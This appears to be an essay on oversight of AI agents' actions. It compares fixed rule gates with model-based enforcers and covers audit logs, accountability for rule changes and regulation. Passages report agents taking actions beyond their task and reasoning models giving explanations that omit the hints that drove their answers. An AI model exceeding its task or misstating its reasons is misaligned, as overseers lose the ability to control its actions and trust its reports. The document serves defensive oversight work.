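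Estimating a price differs from reviewing an access rule, and the participants weren't specialists. Still, a company could easily ask reviewers to write down how the gate should treat several requests before they read the new rule. A reviewer who compares the airline's basic-economy rule with the sentence it came from may well approve it, but might check the rest of the policy if first asked to decide whether a customer can pay for a better cabin.

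### Measuring legibility

A company shouldn't rely on asking people whether they understand its rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent. Some had to approve or block each action themselves, some had a model review actions first, and some set standing rules. The group with standing rules blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 54% for the group with model review and 60% for the group that decided on each action. Yet the three groups gave similar ratings for how well they understood the system and how predictable it was.

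Four measures would be more useful:

| Measure | How to collect it |
|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | Give reviewers sample requests with the relevant facts, and compare their predictions with the gate's decisions |
| Rules per decision | Count the rules that apply to each tool call |
| Share of facts from models | Among the facts those rules test, count how many came from a learned model |
| Time to explain | Time how long somebody who didn't write the rules takes to find the rules and facts behind a logged decision |

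A reviewer's measured prediction accuracy depends on which calls are sampled. If a gate allows 98% of calls, a reviewer who always answers "allowed" will be right about 98% of the time on a random sample. The sample should therefore contain similar numbers of allowed and blocked calls, along with requests that the old and new rules treat differently, which a solver can find. It also has to be fairly large. If a reviewer gets 45 out of 50 right, the true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%.

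A company that reports the average number of rules per decision should also report the highest number, because an average can hide a few tools that dozens of rules affect. In firewalls, the order of the rules can matter too, which makes it hard to add or delete one safely. Karlstad University's *Firewalls* reports that formal measures of a firewall's rules correlated strongly with how usable administrators found the rules. This suggests that such measures are worth collecting, although administrators may still misread rules they find usable.

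A low share of facts from models can be misleading, because one of those facts may still determine the outcome. If a rule tests nine booking records and a risk score, the share is 10%, but the score may determine the outcome of every close case. The company should therefore also count the decisions that a different output from the model would have reversed.

### Plain language and varying verdicts

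The policies that adaptive enforcers use are easier to read than Cedar. Wang and colleagues consider formal rule languages inaccessible to ordinary users. But an easily read sentence can still have two meanings. Vatsa and colleagues give the example "The producer may also download any track", which could mean that producers have access even if they aren't in the band, or that a band member must also be the producer to have access. A formal rule has only one of these meanings, but an adaptive enforcer's model has to interpret the sentence each time it applies the policy.

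A model's interpretation may sometimes be closer to what people expect. Tonni tested whether software could identify pairs of differently worded requests that belonged to the same task. Exact matching identified only 3 of 12 such pairs, while a language model identified 11 and didn't wrongly match any of 12 unrelated pairs. But an AI system had drafted the answer key, so the test partly measured agreement between two models.

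The same model can also interpret the same text differently from one run to the next. Yan had a Claude model classify 20 tools ten times each by what they could do. It labeled the ten clear tools the same way every time, but its labels for the type of action varied for five of the ten difficult ones. Google warns that its enforcer's verdicts can vary too. A fixed gate that uses such labels can avoid this by storing and reusing each one, as Yan's software does. The stored label may be wrong, but a reviewer can look it up.

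### Reasons that may not be causes

An adaptive enforcer can explain its verdict in plain English, as Google's does in its log. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the important causes of a decision and correctly describes how they combined. An explanation can sound sensible without meeting that standard.

Models' explanations often omit factors that influenced their answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models mentioned a hint they had relied on less than 20% of the time. Reasoning models do better than other language models, according to earlier work that *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews, but a model can appear faithful and still omit key factors. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that a model's answers tended to be less faithful to its stated reasoning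 when it was less certain of them. If this also holds for enforcers, their explanations will be least reliable in borderline cases, where people probably need them most.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it predicts what happens when somebody changes the input. In one case, a model misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code used two numbers named "max" and "min", but the one named "max" didn't set the maximum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which is good evidence that the names had misled it. In reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning.

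If an enforcer's explanation for blocking an $89 refund is that the limit is $75, a company could test that explanation by changing the amount to $70 and resubmitting the request, perhaps 30 times because the verdicts may vary. Each explanation needs a separate experiment, and a successful test doesn't rule out other causes.

### Replaying a decision exactly

With a fixed gate, one repetition is enough. Its decision depends only on the policy engine *G*, the rules *R* and the facts *F*:

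decision = *G*(*R*, *F*)

Anyone with all three can reproduce the decision, then change a fact or remove a rule to see whether the result changes. If Jana leaves the banned group, for example, her permission takes effect. Sometimes two rules independently block the same call, so removing only one doesn't change the result. An investigator then has to remove both to find the full cause.

Exact replay requires a more complete log than a list of refusals:

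| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The full text of the rules in force, including inherited files | A later edit may overwrite the old version, as happened at the hospital in Oregon |
| The version and settings of the policy engine | A software update may change how the gate evaluates the same rules |
| The tool call and its arguments | The rules test these directly |
| Every other fact, including the time, group memberships and missing values | A refund rule can give a different answer the next day |
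| Each value that a model supplied, with the model's version and input | The model may return something else if asked again |
| Earlier actions, if a rule tests combinations | Network access may be safe for a weather query but not after the agent has read private files, as Ravindran and Deochake note |
| The decision, the rules that applied and any errors | An investigator needs these to confirm that the replay matches |

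Such a log would contain a lot of customers' private data, so the company would have to restrict access to it and decide how long to keep it.

Replay shows how the rules and facts led to a decision, but not whether the facts were true or the rules sensible. The airline could replay a refused cabin upgrade perfectly and still have been wrong to refuse it. Somebody has to compare the rule with the policy to check it. Vatsa and colleagues make this easier by tagging each approved condition with the sentence it came from.

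A company can keep similar records for an adaptive enforcer, but running the model again may produce a different verdict. Better control of the software might make the verdict reproducible, but reproducing it would not identify a rule to correct.

This advantage of fixed rules is greatest when the facts they depend on are ordinary records, as they mostly are for a bank's payment agent. For a messaging assistant, a model may have to judge whether a link came from a trusted colleague. A replay can show that this judgement decided the case, but it is as hard to establish why the model made it as it would be with an adaptive enforcer.

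## Who answers for a rule change

A replay can identify the rule that blocked a customer's cabin upgrade, but the customer also needs somebody who will answer for that rule. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify what they did. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing the rules is not enough, because it doesn't oblige anybody to examine them.

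For a rule change, this definition gives four conditions:

| Condition | What a fixed gate and its files provide | What the organisation has to add |
|---|---|---|
| A named person made or approved the change | The account that saved the edit, if there is a version history | Personal accounts, and one approver for each change |
| Somebody recorded the reasons | Sometimes the policy sentence behind the rule, as in NOMOS | Why the editor read the sentence that way |
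| Somebody independent can review the change | Rules and decisions that a reviewer can reproduce | A reviewer with access, time and the power to object |
| Consequences or redress can follow | A refusal that names the rule | A complaints process, and money or authority to put things right |

The gate makes all four easier to meet but doesn't guarantee any of them. The organisation has to supply the rest, starting with what Hart called rules of change.

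### Colorado's benefits system

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American law professor Danielle Citron, describes what happened when a government met almost none of these conditions. In September 2004 Colorado launched a computer system that decided who qualified for food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. It was built much like a modern gate. A contractor, EDS, wrote the engine that evaluated the rules, and the state's programmers wrote the rules in "decision tables".

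Between then and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. Some examples:

| What the system did | What the law required |
|---|---|
| Applied income and asset limits to Medicaid patients with breast or cervical cancer | No such limits |
| Refused Medicaid to pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility" | No such condition |
| Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems | A drug conviction alone did not disqualify anyone |
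| Ignored phone bills when calculating food stamps | Phone bills counted as an expense |
| Gave food stamps to students who worked too little to qualify | At least 20 hours of work a week |

The last rule allowed cases it should have denied, while the others withheld help from people who were entitled to it. In all, the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid benefits in six months.

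Citron mainly objects that the programmers changed public policy without meaning to. When an American agency makes a new rule for large numbers of people, it normally has to announce the rule and consider the public's comments. Colorado's programmers changed the rules while translating them into code, and the public could neither see nor object to the new versions. A review of the field, *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), likewise finds that programmers of benefits systems introduced wrong rules more often through mistakes or inattention than on purpose.

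County workers reviewed the system's decisions and made them final, but this didn't prevent the errors. Citron blames automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. When workers noticed mistakes, they often entered made-up data to get the right result. Officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. A newspaper reported in May 2005 that the system was wrongly cutting off cancer patients, but the programmers didn't correct the rule until March 2007.

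Even after an error was corrected, it was hard to put things right for the people affected, because the system kept no history of how it had reached each decision and could not list the people it had turned down. A woman who was denied the extra food stamps meant for homeless people could not find out whether a worker had entered a fact wrongly or a programmer had written a bad rule. The difference mattered legally, because a hearing can correct a wrong fact about one person, while a new rule should have gone through public consultation.

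The state bore most of the consequences. Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 for food stamp errors, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). A class action on behalf of claimants was still ongoing when Citron wrote. Since 2018 the consulting company Deloitte has programmed the system's updates for $30–50 million a year. According to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025), the state must pay for a minimum number of hours whether it needs them or not. Payment by the hour doesn't in itself penalise a contractor for writing a bad rule.

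### The problem of many hands

Policy officials, state programmers, a contractor and county workers all handled Colorado's rules. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers would make this situation common, and she called it the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a system, the most visible cause of a failure is often far from the decision that led to it.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) sets out four levels of the problem. No single person in a company makes all the decisions about its software. Different teams write different parts, often using code from outside. The finished program depends on other programs and runs on hardware that can also fail. Machine learning adds the people who chose the data, trained the model and decided which version to release. A company may also build on another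 company's general-purpose model without anyone having checked whether it suits the job.

Suppose a company's gate blocks any payment with a fraud score above 0.8. A language model drafted the rule, a reviewer called Dana approved it in March, and an outside vendor's classifier supplies the score. In June the vendor retrains the classifier, and the score for a certain type of fake invoice drops from 0.85 to 0.70. The gate then lets an agent pay $40,000 to a fraudster. Everyone involved has a defence:

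| Who | What they did | Their defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | Supplied the model that drafted the rule | The company chose to use the draft |
| Rule editor | Asked for the draft | It passed review |
| Dana | Approved the rule | It blocked these invoices in March |
| Vendor | Retrained the classifier | The new version is more accurate overall |
| Administrator | Left automatic updates on | Nobody had changed the rule |

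Even if all five statements are true, Dana may still get the blame, because hers is the only name on the approval. An article on AIhub describes this position as a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Elish's term for the person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. The article adds that this person also does much of the work that prevents failures, for which the AI gets the credit. If Dana corrects one draft in ten before approving it, the company may look at the rules in use, conclude that its drafting model is excellent, and give her less time for each review.

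The company can reduce the problem by deciding in advance who is responsible for what. It could name someone to approve each new version of the classifier, and its contract could require the vendor to announce updates and pay for certain losses. BTW Media divides responsibility for Google's 2025 outage in a similar way. It holds Google responsible for checking its policy data, and customers responsible for knowing which of their operations depended on Google's systems.

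### Proving which rule the gate applied

Dana might at least want to prove that the gate applied the rule she approved. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, worked out how an organisation can prove this even if its rules have to stay secret. They call the goal procedural regularity, which has four parts:

- The organisation uses the same rule for every decision.
- It fixes and records the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect.
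- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- Nobody with an interest in the result controls any random inputs.

A deterministic gate helps with the first and third parts while its rules stay the same. It doesn't secure the second part, because an employee could loosen a rule at 9:00, send a payment to a friend at 9:01 and restore the rule at 9:02. If the employee can also edit the logs, an investigator will find only the original rule.

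Kroll and colleagues propose a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. In a simple version, the company takes its rule file *R* and a secret key *k* and computes a short code:

*c* = *H*(*R*, *k*)

The function *H* makes it practically impossible to work out the file *R* from the code *c*, or to find a different file and key that give the same code. The company publishes *c* on the day the rules take effect. In a dispute, it gives *R* and the key *k* to the court, which repeats the calculation. A match proves that the company had exactly this file on that date.

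The company still has to show that the gate used this file. To do so, it can also commit to the facts of the case and to the decision. A zero-knowledge proof can then show, without revealing the rule or the customer's data, that the committed rule gives the committed decision when applied to the committed facts. The company could still refuse to open a commitment, but a court could then assume that the contents would hurt the company's case.

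In Dana's case, such a proof would show that the gate compared a score of 0.70 with her limit of 0.8 and correctly allowed the payment. It would clear her of tampering and direct attention to the score. Like a replay, it could not show whether the score was right or the limit sensible. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a verified rule may be bad policy. In Colorado, this method could have proved that the system refused every cancer patient under the same unlawful rule. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017), a reply to Kroll and colleagues, argues that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code.

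### What the law requires when an AI system changes

Regulators in the United States and the European Union both let companies get certain changes approved in advance. The American version applies to medical devices. A manufacturer may have to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it changes an authorised device, which would be impractical for software that developers retrain often. In 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device.

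The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the agency's final guidance on such plans for AI software and follows a December 2024 version. A plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Updates that the plan covers need no new application, but some other changes still do (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

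A company could borrow the idea for its fraud classifier. The plan might let the vendor retrain the classifier on new invoices if each version catches at least as many of 1,000 known frauds as the previous one. The classifier in the earlier invented example would probably fail such a test, because its second version caught 80% of harmful actions instead of 90%. Whoever signs the plan would answer for every version released under it, even if nobody approves the versions one by one. This works only if the plan sets real limits, since one that permits "improvements to accuracy" would allow almost any change.

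The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The provider, usually the developer, must assess such a system before putting it on the market, and a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning in use do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

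Article 25 of the EU AI Act covers responsibility when more than one party shapes a system. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, if the system remains high-risk. A bank that bought a credit-scoring agent and rewrote the rules around it could therefore become answerable for the whole system.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

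The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules defined by people, which leaves a gap for fixed gates. Colorado's system would probably fall outside the Act, despite its hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. A gate with handwritten rules might also fall outside if it stood alone, although the Act may cover the AI agent it controls. A gate whose rules a model drafted is harder to classify. An agent that rebooks flights is neither a medical device nor an obvious high-risk case, so its owner's accountability depends mainly on contracts, ordinary liability law and the company's own procedures.

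### Measuring accountability

A company can check its procedures with four figures:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Named approval | Changes with a named approver ÷ all changes |
| Independent review | Changes reviewed by someone other than the author ÷ all changes |
| Traceability | Decisions linked to a stored version of the rules ÷ all decisions |
| Time to redress | Days from a wrong decision until the affected person gets what they are owed |

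The first two depend on what counts as a change. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company edited its rules 400 times last year and a named person approved 380 of those edits, or 95%. If users also added 1,000 exceptions by clicking "always allow" and the vendor released ten versions of the classifier, all without a named approver, the share falls to 380 out of 1,410, or 27%. The lower figure is a better measure because all these changes affect what the agent may do. The company should also check how many changes each person approves, since someone who approved 200 rules in an afternoon probably didn't review them carefully.

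If a system makes a million decisions a day, an average traceability of 99.9% still leaves 1,000 a day that nobody can link to a rule. These may come mostly from periods when the system was failing, which an investigator most needs to understand.

Time to redress is the hardest of the four to game. It keeps running after the rule is repaired, since a customer who lost an upgrade in May gains nothing from a correct rule in June. The company should also report open cases, because an average of settled ones leaves out the slowest. Some people won't know they were wronged, so the company should replay old decisions after each repair to find them. Colorado could not have done this reliably without case histories.

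### Fixed gates and adaptive enforcers

The same measures apply to an adaptive enforcer, which could score well on the first two. The developer of the model version is mainly responsible, while the company answers for the policy it wrote. With only a few versions a year, each could easily have a named approver and an independent review.

The best argument for the adaptive enforcer is that it involves fewer people. Colorado's officials had a lawful policy, and many of the errors arose when programmers translated it into code. A model that applies the written policy directly skips that translation, and the public can read and debate the text it applies. A large developer can also correct a fault for all its customers at once and can afford to compensate them. But it may not have to compensate them, because software companies use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what they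 sell. Nissenbaum counted this "ownership without liability" among the barriers to accountability. Customers may also disagree with the developer about whether a wrong verdict came from the model or from a badly worded policy.

The case for the fixed gate is that somebody can prove a written rule wrong. Citron could count Colorado's incorrect rules because the state kept notes of its corrections, and she could compare each rule with the law it broke. A court can order an agency to delete such a rule. A learned model's errors are easier to excuse. Cooper and colleagues describe a skin-cancer detector that is promised to be 94% accurate. Its developer can call any wrong diagnosis one of the expected 6%, so the patient has trouble showing that anybody was at fault.

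Ho, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that one state agency now says its AI system "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules. If that system started refusing cancer patients, a court might find no faulty line to strike out and no programmer who had written one. Colorado's cancer rule did have such a line, but the state took almost two years after the newspaper report to correct it. People harmed by a readable rule therefore still need someone with the power to make its owner change it.
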